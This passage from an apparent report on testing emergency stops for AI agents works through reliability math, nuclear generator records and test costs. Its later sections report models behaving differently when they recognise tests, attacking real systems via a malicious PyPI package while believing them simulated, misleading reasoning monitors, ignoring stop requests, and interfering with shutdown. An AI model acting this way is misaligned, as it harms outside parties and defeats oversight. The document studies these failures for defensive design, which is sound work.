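The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety systems that face rare demands into four "safety integrity levels" by their average probability of failure. The lowest level runs from 1% to 10%, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so the fourth runs from 0.001% to 0.01% (Green 2016, *Proof Testing*). An insurer with a 12% chance of failure would miss even the lowest level. No company could demonstrate the second level by testing one system every month. Engineers instead calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of the components, which they know from many similar ones.

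The 22% bound is consistent with the earlier 2% figure for monthly tests, because the 2% relies on an assumed fault rate and the bound relies on the insurer's own results. The bound is also slightly pessimistic, because a regular test comes at the end of the interval, when a fault is most likely to be present, and a fraud may come earlier.

If the stop fails one of 12 tests, the upper bound on its failure probability rises from 22% to 34%, and the insurer would need 473 tests in total, with no other failures, to show that the probability is below 1%. The insurer can reasonably ignore the failed test if a repair really removed the cause, but it should then start counting again, because the repaired stop is different from the one that passed the other 11 tests.

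The formula depends on three assumptions, and all of them can fail in AI services. One is that the tests are independent. An engineer could cancel and restore the agent's key 299 times in an afternoon, but the same software given the same input will nearly always do the same thing, so the last 298 passes would add almost no evidence. Cloudflare's kill switch had worked every time until engineers used it on a new type of rule. The insurer should vary the hour, the person on duty, the payment route and the type of fraud to make its tests more independent.

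The tests also have to resemble real demands. Managers and models may behave differently if a demand looks like a test, so passes are stronger evidence about the payment system than about the managers or the models.

AI services most clearly break the third assumption, that the system stays the same. If the supplier updates the insurer's model every four months, only the last four of 12 monthly passes test the current version, and four passes give an upper bound of 53%. The insurer can still use some of the earlier passes, because a new model does not change the payment system's code. It could count passes separately for each part of the stop and restart only the counts that a change might affect.

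### The record of emergency diesel generators

The best public record of how often a seldom-used fallback works comes from US nuclear plants. Each plant has emergency generators, mostly diesel, that must start when the plant loses outside power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-56* reports that generators at operating plants were once starting only about 94% of the time, against a goal of 99% for new plants. The commission paid for a university study that examined the causes and recommended corrections.

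Nuclear plants test their emergency generators regularly. The rules for one plant, in NRC's *Emergency Power System Periodic Tests*, require staff to start each generator every month, connect it alongside the other power sources and load it to its rated 3,000 kilowatts without affecting normal operation. Under the NRC's older testing guide, a generator fails if it does not start, accelerate and take its full load within the prescribed time, or does not carry that load for as long as required. The commission is still refining the rules, and NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) asks for comments on a proposed fifth revision.

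Ma (2025), in *System Study*, reports data from 93 reactors for the years 1998 to 2024. The figures for 2024 were as follows.

| What could go wrong | Record in 2024 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The generator does not start | 8 failures in 3,828 starts | 0.2% per start |
| It starts but fails while taking load or in its first hour | 9 failures in 3,325 attempts | 0.3% per attempt |
| It fails after the first hour | 6 failures in 7,589 hours | 0.08% per hour |
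| It is out of service for tests or maintenance | 25,772 hours | 1.4% of the time |

From 2015 to 2024, generators failed to start in 85 of 39,194 attempts, also 0.2%. This is a large improvement on the early 6%, but failures may have been counted differently for the two figures, and the plants changed their equipment and maintenance as well as their testing.

In 2024 a generator was about seven times as likely to be out of service as to fail to start. Grant, Poloski and colleagues (1996) found a similar imbalance in *Emergency Diesel Generator Power System Reliability 1987–1993*. They estimated a 4.4% chance that a generator would not do its job over eight hours, and attributed about 70% of that chance to maintenance in progress when the generator was needed. Maintenance took generators out of service about 3% of the time, compared with the 0.7% assumed in the technical basis for the federal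 rule on blackouts. The insurer should likewise record every hour its stop is unavailable because of testing, updates or repairs, since those hours may matter more than hidden faults.

The nuclear industry can measure such low failure rates because it pools its results. To show a failure probability below 1%, a single generator would need 299 starts in a row without a failure, which would take 18 years at about 16 starts a year. All the plants together make more than 299 starts in a month. Companies that use the same AI supplier could also share test results, but they would gain less because copies of the same switch share the same bugs, while diesel engines of the same type can wear differently.

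Records of real voltage losses can also be used to check whether the generators' tests predict real performance. More than 95% of all starts are tests, so *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) separately examines starts since 2003 that happened because a generator's part of the plant had actually lost voltage. None of these 597 starts failed, compared with 1.3 failures expected from the industry's average rate. In 347 cases where the generators also had to take load, there was one failure, compared with 1.1 expected. In 5,346 hours of longer running, there were four failures, compared with 6.3 expected.

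This is good evidence that the tests are not badly misleading. It cannot exclude a small difference, because even 597 starts without a failure give an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate, more than twice the rate in tests. Generators are also a favourable case, because an engine does much the same thing in a test as in an emergency.

Even here, short tests could miss faults. Besides the monthly tests, plants ran an endurance test about every 18 months. Grant and colleagues found that many of the leaking or loose parts that stopped generators in these long tests showed up only after more than an hour, so the shorter monthly test might not have revealed them. The insurer's 15-minute stop has the same weakness, because the queue and the strain on staff take hours to build up.

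Grant and colleagues also describe generators that shut down during real demands because of faulty signals from temperature and pressure switches. In about half of these cases, staff found no cause for the faulty signal and restarted the generator without repairing anything. If the insurer's stop fails once and then works when an engineer tries again, the insurer should still record a failure, because an intermittent fault is probably still there.

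### Testing after each change

The formulas assume that faults arise at a constant rate. That fairly describes corrosion or wear, but software deteriorates only when somebody changes it or something it relies on. So most new faults in an AI fallback probably come with a new model, tool or permission, as the second set of keys did in March.

Changes cause faults even in diesel generators. Grant and colleagues attributed many of the leaks and loose parts to maintenance errors such as faulty assembly, along with vibration and wear. Plants therefore test a generator after working on it. Ma excludes failures caused by maintenance from the statistics if these tests reveal them, so the low published rates describe generators that have already been checked this way. Britain's regulator, HSE, lists modification as a separate criterion in its *Discipline guidance* on the evidence that hazardous sites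 should supply about their safety systems.

The timing of tests can matter more than their number. Suppose that all the insurer's faults arrive with its four model updates a year, still at a rate of one fault every two years. Four tests a year on dates unrelated to the updates leave a 6% chance of failure. Four tests a year, each on the day after an update, leave each fault in place for only one day:

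0.5 × 1/365 = 0.14%

Some faults arise without any change that the insurer knows about. For example, an access certificate expires, a trained employee leaves, or the supplier alters the model without saying so. If these make up a fifth of all faults and the insurer adds quarterly tests to its four tests after updates, its chance of failure would be about 1.4%, compared with 2% for 12 monthly tests. This assumes that the tests find every fault, so faults that only a long stop reveals would add to this risk.

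The formulas assume that a fraud is equally likely at any time, but a model update may make the agent easier to fool and, at the same time, break the fallback to the earlier model. The risk is then highest in the days after the update, which a yearly average doesn't show. Where possible, the insurer should test the fallback before the new version handles any live claims, and again soon afterwards.

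After a change, the insurer can test only the parts of the fallback that the change might have affected, since repeating every test each time would be wasteful.

| Change | A fault it could introduce | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The earlier model can't read records that the new one writes | Return 5% of claims to the earlier model |
| New tool | The agent can make payments by a route that the stop does not block | Stop the agent, then try a trial payment through the tool |
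| New permission or key | The stop cancels only the old keys | Stop the agent, then try every key |
| New duty roster | The person on call cannot use the switch | An unannounced alert, with the order to stop intercepted |
| New version of the switch itself | Any | A full test of the stop on a copy, then in live service |
| Unannounced change by the supplier | The fraud alarm no longer recognises the agent's mistakes | A daily check of the model's version and its answers to fixed claims, followed by false claims if either differs |

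An insurer that changes something every day cannot run a live test each time. It can run automated trial payments on a test copy with every change, and group the riskier changes into a few scheduled releases, each with a live test. If it runs its yearly long stop just after the largest release, it will soon find new faults that the shorter tests miss.

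## What testing in live service costs

Each test of the insurer's stop delays claims, takes staff away from their other work, and occasionally breaks something that was working. The previous section left out these costs and compared test intervals only by the chance of failure they leave, which would favor testing every day. The insurer therefore needs to put a price on each test and compare it with the losses the test prevents.

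### What to count

There are seven kinds of cost, and the insurer should measure each as a difference from an ordinary day.

| Cost | How the insurer can measure it |
|---|---|
| Staff time | Hours spent planning, running and reviewing the test, including other work put aside |
| Delayed or lost work | Waiting time added up over all claims, and the number of customers who give up |
| Poorer answers from the backup | Error rate in a sample of the backup's decisions, minus the agent's usual error rate |
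| Failed restoration | How often a restart overruns, multiplied by the extra delay |
| Outages the test causes | The chance of an outage, multiplied by what it would cost |
| Harm to people who rely on the service | Follow-up calls to customers whose claims waited, the most urgent first |
| Information given to attackers | What a hired team can work out by watching the test from outside |

The costs of testing exclude the cost of building the switch. In an interview for TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Monique Bhargava called building the graduated stops that the bill would require "costly and burdensome." A company pays for that work whether or not it tests the result, so the expense is irrelevant to how often it should test.

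Some losses are much easier to measure than others. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which classifies 156 severe incidents in running language models, lists lost revenue, higher support costs and damage to reputation as their consequences. A company can find the first two in its accounts, but damage to reputation may take months to appear, and by then it has many other possible causes.

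Harm to customers is hard to price for a different reason. A day's delay matters little to most claimants but a great deal to a family living in a hotel after a fire, and an average over all claims obscures the harm to that family. It is better to treat serious harm as a limit on what a test may do, set through exclusions and abort conditions, than to add it to the total cost.

Attackers can also learn from a test. A fraudster with several claims in progress might notice when payments stop, and infer what level of payments sets off the alarm or at what hour nobody answers it. Secrecy also causes problems. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it altered the model's answers without notice if it suspected a user of distillation, which means training another model on the answers. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that researchers objected because hidden changes could distort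 their evaluations. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, which may also make it easier to probe. The insurer can tell customers that it runs tests without publishing the thresholds.

### Measured losses from a withdrawn model

Fable 5 also provides some of the best evidence on what people lose when they have to use a backup. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all customers because of the export order described earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. that day, so customers had no time to prepare, but all the company's other models stayed available. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's 30 June announcement that the government had lifted the controls and access would start to return the next day.

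Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked the GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days. While Fable 5 was available, 82% of their pull requests named it. During the suspension, fewer than 1% named it and 75% named Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark.

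The output of developers who had used Fable 5 hardly changed. Each opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. Using 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5 as a control group, Hua estimated that access to it raised the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

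This is good evidence that a close substitute can keep work moving, but weak evidence that nothing was lost. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. These figures don't show whether developers accepted slightly worse code or worked longer to fix it. Three days is also too short to build a business process around a model. An insurer that had relied on a model for a year would probably find it harder to switch.

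The developers did not resume their earlier pattern of use when access returned. In the following two weeks, only 27% of their pull requests named Fable 5. Price may be part of the reason, since Anthropic had planned to start charging subscribers separately for the model on 23 June.

Italy's block of ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 had a similarly small effect. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 36,000 GitHub users that found no overall change in experienced developers' productivity, apart from minor slowdowns in simple tasks such as debugging. In the study, less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. The review includes the caveats that the ban was short and that some developers may never have used ChatGPT or may have evaded the block. *Beyond Code* (2025) also reports that the ban had no significant overall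 effect on the quantity or quality of output.

Accounts of the disruption to businesses contain hardly any figures. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and that the suspension alarmed European executives who had never seriously considered losing access to American models, but gives no figure for any company's losses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every direct or indirect connection to the suspended models, disable or reroute it, and record when access ended and which substitute took over. All of this takes staff time, and a company that rehearses a change of model can do much of it in advance and record the hours it takes.

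### The price of two tests

All the insurer's figures here are invented. Its small test is the 15-minute unannounced stop, and its full test is the two-hour stop in which staff decide claims by hand.

Delay can be measured in claim-hours, where one claim-hour is one claim waiting for one hour. In the small test the queue rises to 250 claims and is gone an hour and a half after the stop began. In the full test it rises to 1,800 and lasts eight hours. The average queue is half the peak in both cases:

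small test: 250 / 2 × 1.5 = 188 claim-hours

full test: 1,800 / 2 × 8 = 7,200 claim-hours

Failed restarts add to the delay. Suppose that 3% of restarts fail and keep the agent down for two hours in the small test, or for two extra hours in the full one. A failed restart then delays claims by a total of 12,000 claim-hours in the small test or 28,800 in the full one, which raises the average delays to about 540 and 7,850 claim-hours. If each claim-hour costs the insurer $9 in phone calls, complaints and late-payment penalties, the average delay costs about $5,000 for the small test and $70,000 for the full one.

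| | Small test | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Delay, including failed restarts | $5,000 | $70,000 |
| Chance of a $10 million outage | 0.05%, or $5,000 | 1%, or $100,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $200,000 |

These totals assume that staff decide claims as well as the agent does, and exclude harm to customers and information given to attackers. Testing the earlier model would cause little delay, but if it got 3 claims in 100 wrong and the current model got 1, using it for all claims for two hours would add 40 wrong decisions.

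The chance of an outage accounts for half the cost of the full test, and it is the figure the insurer knows least about. The insurer would need 299 full tests without an outage to show that the chance is below 1%. If thechance is actually 4%, each full test costs $500,000. The cost of an outage is also uncertain. Candea and colleagues cited downtime costs of $200,000 an hour for an online retailer like Amazon and $6 million an hour for a stockbroker. At those rates, which are more than twenty years old, $10 million would cover 50 hours of downtime for the retailer or 100 minutes for the stockbroker.

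### The cheapest interval

The insurer wants the interval that minimises the cost of testing plus the expected loss from faults that the tests have not yet found. Let C be the cost of a test and τ the interval in years. Let λ be the yearly rate of the faults that this test reveals, d the yearly rate of demands, and L the extra loss if the fallback fails when needed. The average probability of failure on demand is about λτ/2, so

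yearly cost = C/τ + λdLτ/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The product of the two terms is the same for every τ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

τ = √(2C / (λdL))

At the cheapest interval, the insurer spends as much on tests as it expects to lose through undiscovered faults.

Suppose that a fraud large enough to cost $20 million if the stop fails comes once in five years, so d = 0.2. (The frauds of the previous section were smaller and more frequent.) A loss of that size could arise if the stop seemed to work while a forgotten key went on paying out $100,000 an hour for eight days. As before, faults arise at 0.5 a year, and the small test reveals 80% of them. For those, λ = 0.4 and

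τ = √(2 × 20,000 / (0.4 × 0.2 × 20,000,000)) = 0.158 years, or about 58 days

Only a full test reveals the other 0.1 faults a year:

τ = √(2 × 200,000 / (0.1 × 0.2 × 20,000,000)) = 1 year

On this schedule, the tests and the remaining expected losses total about $650,000 a year. An insurer that never tested would discover a fault in its stop only when a fraud exposed it. The stop would fail in about 71% of large frauds, costing an average of $2.9 million a year.

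Testing twice as often as the formula recommends, or half as often, raises the total cost by only 25%, so the interval does not have to be exact. Running the small test every month, which is easier to plan around, would cost the insurer about $54,000 a year more than the minimum.

The formula can also be solved for L to find the loss that a given schedule implies. Monthly small tests would be the cheapest choice if L were $72 million. A manager who insists on monthly tests but thinks a failed stop could cost no more than $5 million should reconsider either the schedule or the estimate.

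### Catastrophic and unknown losses

The interval depends on the square root of L, so a loss 100 times as large calls for tests only ten times as often.

| Loss if the stop fails | Small tests | Full tests | Tests and expected losses, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Every 6 months | Every 3 years | $0.2 million |
| $20 million | Every 58 days | Every year | $0.65 million |
| $200 million | Every 18 days | Every 4 months | $2.1 million |
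| $2 billion | Every 6 days | Every 5 weeks | $6.5 million |

The testing schedule in the last row would make little sense for an insurer. Ten full tests a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a $10 million outage, would cause one such outage about every ten years, and customers would face an eight-hour disruption every five weeks. At this level of risk, it makes more sense to change the other terms of the formula. A second, independent switch makes the stop less likely to fail. A limit on the agent's total daily payments, enforced by the payment system, reduces L. Based on the table, a limit that cut the worst loss from $200 million to $20 million would save $1.4 million a year, probably far more than it cost to build.

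No sum of money can adequately represent some losses. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, its developer cannot enter a sensible L, and the interval shrinks to zero as L grows without limit. The developer should instead set the highest probability of failure it will accept and find the cheapest combination of tests and design changes that achieves it. If no combination does, the remaining option is to restrict what the model can do until one does.

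More often L is finite but unknown. The expected loss is proportional to L, so the insurer should use the average of the losses it considers possible, which can be far from the most likely one. Suppose it thinks a failed stop would cost $2 million in nine cases out of ten and $182 million in the tenth. The average is $20 million, so the right intervals are still 58 days and a year. If the insurer planned for a $2 million loss, it would run a full test only every three years. The same reasoning applies to d, which is usually just as uncertain.

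### Tests that did harm

The formula assumes that a test leaves the fallback as good as it was before, which was not always true of emergency diesel generators at American nuclear plants. To show that the generators would be ready in the worst kind of accident, plants started them cold and brought them to full speed in 10 to 12 seconds and to full load within 45. In July 1984, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote to all plants in *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* that cold fast starts caused "premature diesel engine degradation", and asked each plant how it would reduce them. In 1985, an NRC notice reported that Detroit Edison had attributed an engine failure at its Fermi plant to poor lubrication during fast starts.

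*Results of Diesel Generator Aging Study* (Beckjord, 1989) reports that plants could then cut cold fast starts to one every 184 days, and warm and lubricate the engines before the other monthly tests. The study attributed 27% of 1,984 generator failures over 20 years to vibration, thermal shock and extreme loading, the largest group of causes, though fast starts were only one source of these stresses. It recommended starting the engine over about 30 seconds and adding load over 5 to 30 minutes. Experts consulted for the study concluded that this gentler test was adequate for every component, except possibly some relays that staff could test separately. The NRC's summary of a later revision to its testing guide lists the elimination of cold fast starts among the changes.

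The harsh test imitated the emergency more closely, which was also why it damaged the engine. The plants made most tests somewhat less realistic and kept an occasional severe one, much as the insurer runs many 15-minute stops and a single long one each year.

Software does not wear out in this way, but a test can still leave a fault behind. To test the full stop, engineers cancel the agent's keys and issue new ones. Somebody may forget to add a new key to the list that the switch cancels. If one test in 50 leaves such a fault until the next test, the stop is faulty at least 2% of the time, however often the insurer tests. With the earlier figures, that costs $80,000 a year. A quick check of the switch after each restoration would remove most of this cost. Beckjord reports a similar problem in the plants, where the risk of failure rose after routine engine overhauls.

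The study also recommended recording about 50 measurements during each test run and watching for trends. A plant that only counted failures could test for a year or more and still have only a 60% chance of noticing that a generator's reliability had fallen from 98% to 92%. The insurer can likewise look for trends in the times it already records. If the payment system took 5 seconds to reject the agent's keys in January and 40 in June, something is wrong with the stop, even though it passed both tests.

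A test can also cause the disaster the fallback was meant to prevent, which is much worse than wear. This happened at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, during a directed test of a fallback. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need time to start, and engineers wanted to know whether the turbine, still spinning after its steam was cut off, could power the cooling equipment until then. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the plan was to lower the reactor to about 30% of full power, isolate the emergency cooling system so that it would not start by accident, and shut off the turbine. Four of the eight main pumps would run on the slowing turbine, while the other four had a separate supply. The plant had tried the same test a year earlier, but the voltage had fallen too fast, so this time engineers were testing new voltage regulators.

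The operators went ahead with the test even though the reactor was at about 6% of full power, far below the planned level. As the turbine slowed, the four pumps it powered slowed too. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), an international advisory group's report, found that the reduced flow of water let more steam form in the core, which in this type of reactor increased the nuclear reaction. In a passage reprinted in Nuclear Engineering International, the report calls this "at least in part the cause of the accident". A plant official disputed that finding in the magazine, arguing that the flow fell by only 10% in 36 seconds and that the automatic regulator coped with the effect.

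The test was badly run, however much the slowing pumps contributed to the accident. The Hong Kong Observatory's *The Chernobyl accident* blames poor co-ordination between the operators and the plant's safety staff, and says the operators bypassed some of the safety systems. It also blames defects in the reactor's design, without which the same mistakes would probably have done much less damage.

An insurer's test cannot cause anything comparable, but the same mistakes are easy to make. An engineer might silence the fraud alarm for two hours so that the test does not set it off, and a real fraud during that time would go unseen. The team might go ahead with a full stop when 600 claims are already waiting, because everyone has set the morning aside. A test plan should therefore include conditions for starting as well as for aborting, and list the protections that nobody may switch off.

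### Keeping the fallback in routine use

If a fallback is part of everyday work, ordinary use will reveal many of its faults with little extra effort. Crash-only software, which Candea and Fox proposed in 2003, applies this idea to stopping and starting. Such a program has no separate procedure for an orderly shutdown. Operators stop it by crashing it, and it runs its recovery code every time it starts instead of once every few years.

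A system can restart faster after a crash than after an orderly shutdown. In an informal comparison by Candea and Fox, a Linux system took 75 seconds to restart after a crash and 104 after an orderly shutdown, with no important data lost. When recovery is this quick and safe, an operator can also restart a component they only suspect is faulty, because a false alarm does little harm. Candea and Fox expected crash-only systems to handle less work per second, but accepted this in exchange for more predictable recovery.

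The insurer could use its emergency switch for routine restarts. If the agent runs as 12 copies that each decide 100 claims an hour, the insurer can stop two at a time and still keep up with the 1,000 claims that arrive each hour. Restarting all 12 this way every night would test the switch and the restart on every copy without creating a queue. Candea and colleagues mention a major search engine that restarted all its machines in rotation.

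Crash-only design depends on being able to repeat an interrupted request safely. A payment system can do this by never paying the same claim number twice, but an agent is harder to restart partway through a longer task. The design also does not handle a component that keeps running but gives wrong answers, which is the insurer's main worry.

Anthropic routinely uses a different kind of fallback. It launched Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts at distillation. Opus 4.8 answers the requests they flag, and the user receives a notice. In the company's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because the transfer runs constantly with real users, a fault in it should soon become apparent.

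Testing in live service gives users weaker answers. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes caught harmless requests, and it deliberately sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8 for the time being. According to a later notice on the product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, an update substantially reduced false positives in biology. This helps users, but it also means the fallback is tested less often.

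Companies that want to learn from routine transfers have to count them correctly. According to Anthropic's documentation, a response normally contains a marker wherever another model took over. But once a conversation has moved to the weaker backup model, later requests may go there directly and carry no marker. A customer who counted only markers would underestimate how much the backup was used, and should check which model produced each answer.

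Routine transfers leave several things untested. A backup that handles 5% of the work may not be able to handle all of it. The suspension in June moved Fable 5's users to Opus 4.8 almost at once, but that was an easy case because most of them had been using older models until three days before. Routine transfers also involve no decision by a manager, and they start only when a classifier flags a request. Both models come from the same company, so a lost account or a wider government order could cut off access to both.

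A backup from another supplier would avoid that last problem but introduce others. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use models from several providers, finds that the most dangerous failures are overwhelmingly silent, meaning that the server reports success even though the content is corrupted. It also describes retry storms, in which simple failover software keeps resending failed requests until the extra load causes further failures. Such a storm is unlikely when only a few requests fail at a time, so years of routine use could fail to reveal the risk.

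The savings can still be large. Suppose that restarting nightly and always sending 5% of claims to the earlier model reveals, within a day, three-quarters of the faults the small test would have found. That leaves only 0.1 of those faults a year for the small test to find, and its cheapest interval doubles from 58 days to about 115. The insurer saves around $125,000 a year, minus the cost of the routine use. It should still run the full test once a year, because neither measure creates a queue.

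## Models that recognise tests and agents stopped in mid-task

The calculations so far treat the claims agent like a server, which behaves the same way in a test as in an emergency and leaves little behind when it stops. But an AI agent may recognise a test and act differently because of it, and it may stop halfway through a payment while other programs it started keep running.

### How often models recognise tests

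A model shows evaluation awareness when it thinks, rightly or wrongly, that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests new models before release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends.

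A model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it would have anyway, so the effect on its choices matters more. Anthropic looked for such effects by examining Mythos 5.2's internal states during audits. According to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

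Two experiments measured the change by altering the information available to the model. The first, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gave Claude models a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the author calls it tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

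The second experiment points the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in real use. The evaluations were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large one. A wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

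So a test can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending partly on what the model infers is being tested. The insurer is unlikely to avoid this problem by changing supplier. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to near the American level. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the laboratory Neo Research found that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could recognise tests.

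### Real events taken for a simulation

A model can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to attack a fictional company and retrieve secret data. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

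In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its access credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Despite a great deal of evidence that all this was real, the model treated real internet domains as signs that the simulation was very elaborate, and the security scanners that installed its package as scripted actors.

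Anthropic then checked whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the systems were real. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled what it saw as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise evidence of real systems, but interpreted it differently once it had committed to a course of action.

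In another experiment, the investigators replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to choose the upload, and added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted against outside systems about 45% of the time, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

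Mythos 5 made the same error in a separate set of tests at UK AISI, which had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The investigators advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says in its reasoning that the setting is simulated. For the insurer, an agent that pays a planted false claim has therefore failed, even if it wrote that the claim was a test.

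Frequent tests might also teach models to treat real emergencies as drills, though this is an inference that none of these studies measured. A model that starts every session from the same weights, with nothing carried over, cannot grow used to drills as the insurer's staff can. But many agents keep notes between sessions. If an agent's notes list 24 stops, each followed by a restart within minutes, they give it good evidence that the next stop will end the same way. Suppliers may also train later models on records of how earlier ones were used, including the drills.

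The precautions take little effort. The insurer can keep records of its tests out of the agent's notes and any data it shares for training, and word a test order exactly like a real one. It should never tell an agent connected to real systems that it is in a simulation. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and describes acting as if the consequences may be real as prudent. A similar instruction may help, but the incidents suggest that the insurer shouldn't depend on it.

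### Which parts of a fallback depend on the model

Evaluation awareness can distort a test only where the result depends on the model's behaviour. In every link of the insurer's chain, from detection to restoration, only some parts depend on that behaviour.

| Step | Does not depend on the model | Depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An alarm on the total paid per hour, tested with made-up totals | A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning |
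| Decision | The manager's alert, authority and access | The agent's own account of what it has been doing |
| Action | The payment system rejects the agent's keys | The agent finishes its current claims and stops when asked |
| Proof | Trial payments fail | The agent reports that it has stopped |
| Replacement | The earlier model starts and receives claims | The earlier model decides them correctly |
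| Restoration | New keys work and the queue shrinks | The agent refuses the false claims that fooled it before |

The insurer can test everything in the middle column whatever the model believes. A request that the agent wind down its own work is different. Suppose a model always complies when it recognises a test, but only half the time otherwise. If it recognises 96% of tests, the insurer will see it comply in

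0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 98%

of them. The insurer would need 149 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. With a model that never recognised tests, five would be enough. (The 96% is borrowed from alignment evaluations, and an insurer's tests may be easier or harder to spot.)

Anthropic's investigators replayed Mythos 5's incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, which gives some evidence of how well requests work on an agent that is already doing harm. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. A reminder about scope is weaker than an order to stop, so a plain order might do better. But a fallback that fails 10% of the time at best, and more often if the message arrives a little early, would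 not meet the insurer's specification. Some models have also interfered with their own shutdown in experiments.

Requests are still useful because they can reduce the number of claims left unfinished. The insurer can ask the agent to finish its current claims, then wait 30 seconds and have the payment system reject the agent's keys whether or not it has complied. If the agent ignores the request, the insurer has more unfinished claims to deal with, but the stop still takes effect within the permitted minute. When the agent may be paying fraudsters, the insurer should skip the request, since it wants to prevent the current claims from being finished. If the nightly restarts begin with the same request, the insurer also gets hundreds of results a year from ordinary operation on whether the agent complies, with no special test for the agent to recognise.

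The agent also needs a way to stop itself. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic ran new monitors of this kind on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. They caught two but missed Mythos 5's, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Claude Fable 5's filters, which screen requests for cyberattacks, would have blocked all three. A duty manager who asks the agent to explain an alert could be misled in the same way, so she should look at the payments first.

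The check before a restart is probably the weakest in the insurer's specification, because the agent could refuse the resubmitted claims just because it recognises them as a test. Random re-checks of its real decisions are better evidence, because there is no test for the agent to recognise. For the first few hours after a restart, the insurer could hold all payments while staff check a sample of the claims behind them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly concludes that AISI's own test environments must prevent harm regardless of how the models behave.

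### Stopped between paying and recording

Even a stop that works as intended can interrupt the agent partway through a task. Suppose the agent approves a $2,000 claim and sends the payment order, but the insurer stops it before it can record the result. The claim file then shows only "approved", which leaves it unclear whether the order arrived and the customer got the money.

This will happen at almost every full stop. If the agent pays 600 claims an hour, and 30 seconds pass between sending each order and recording it, the number of payments in that state at any moment averages

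600 × 30 / 3,600 = 5

Suppose three of the five payments went through. If staff pay all five again, the insurer loses $6,000. If they assume all five were paid, two customers get nothing and their files look complete.

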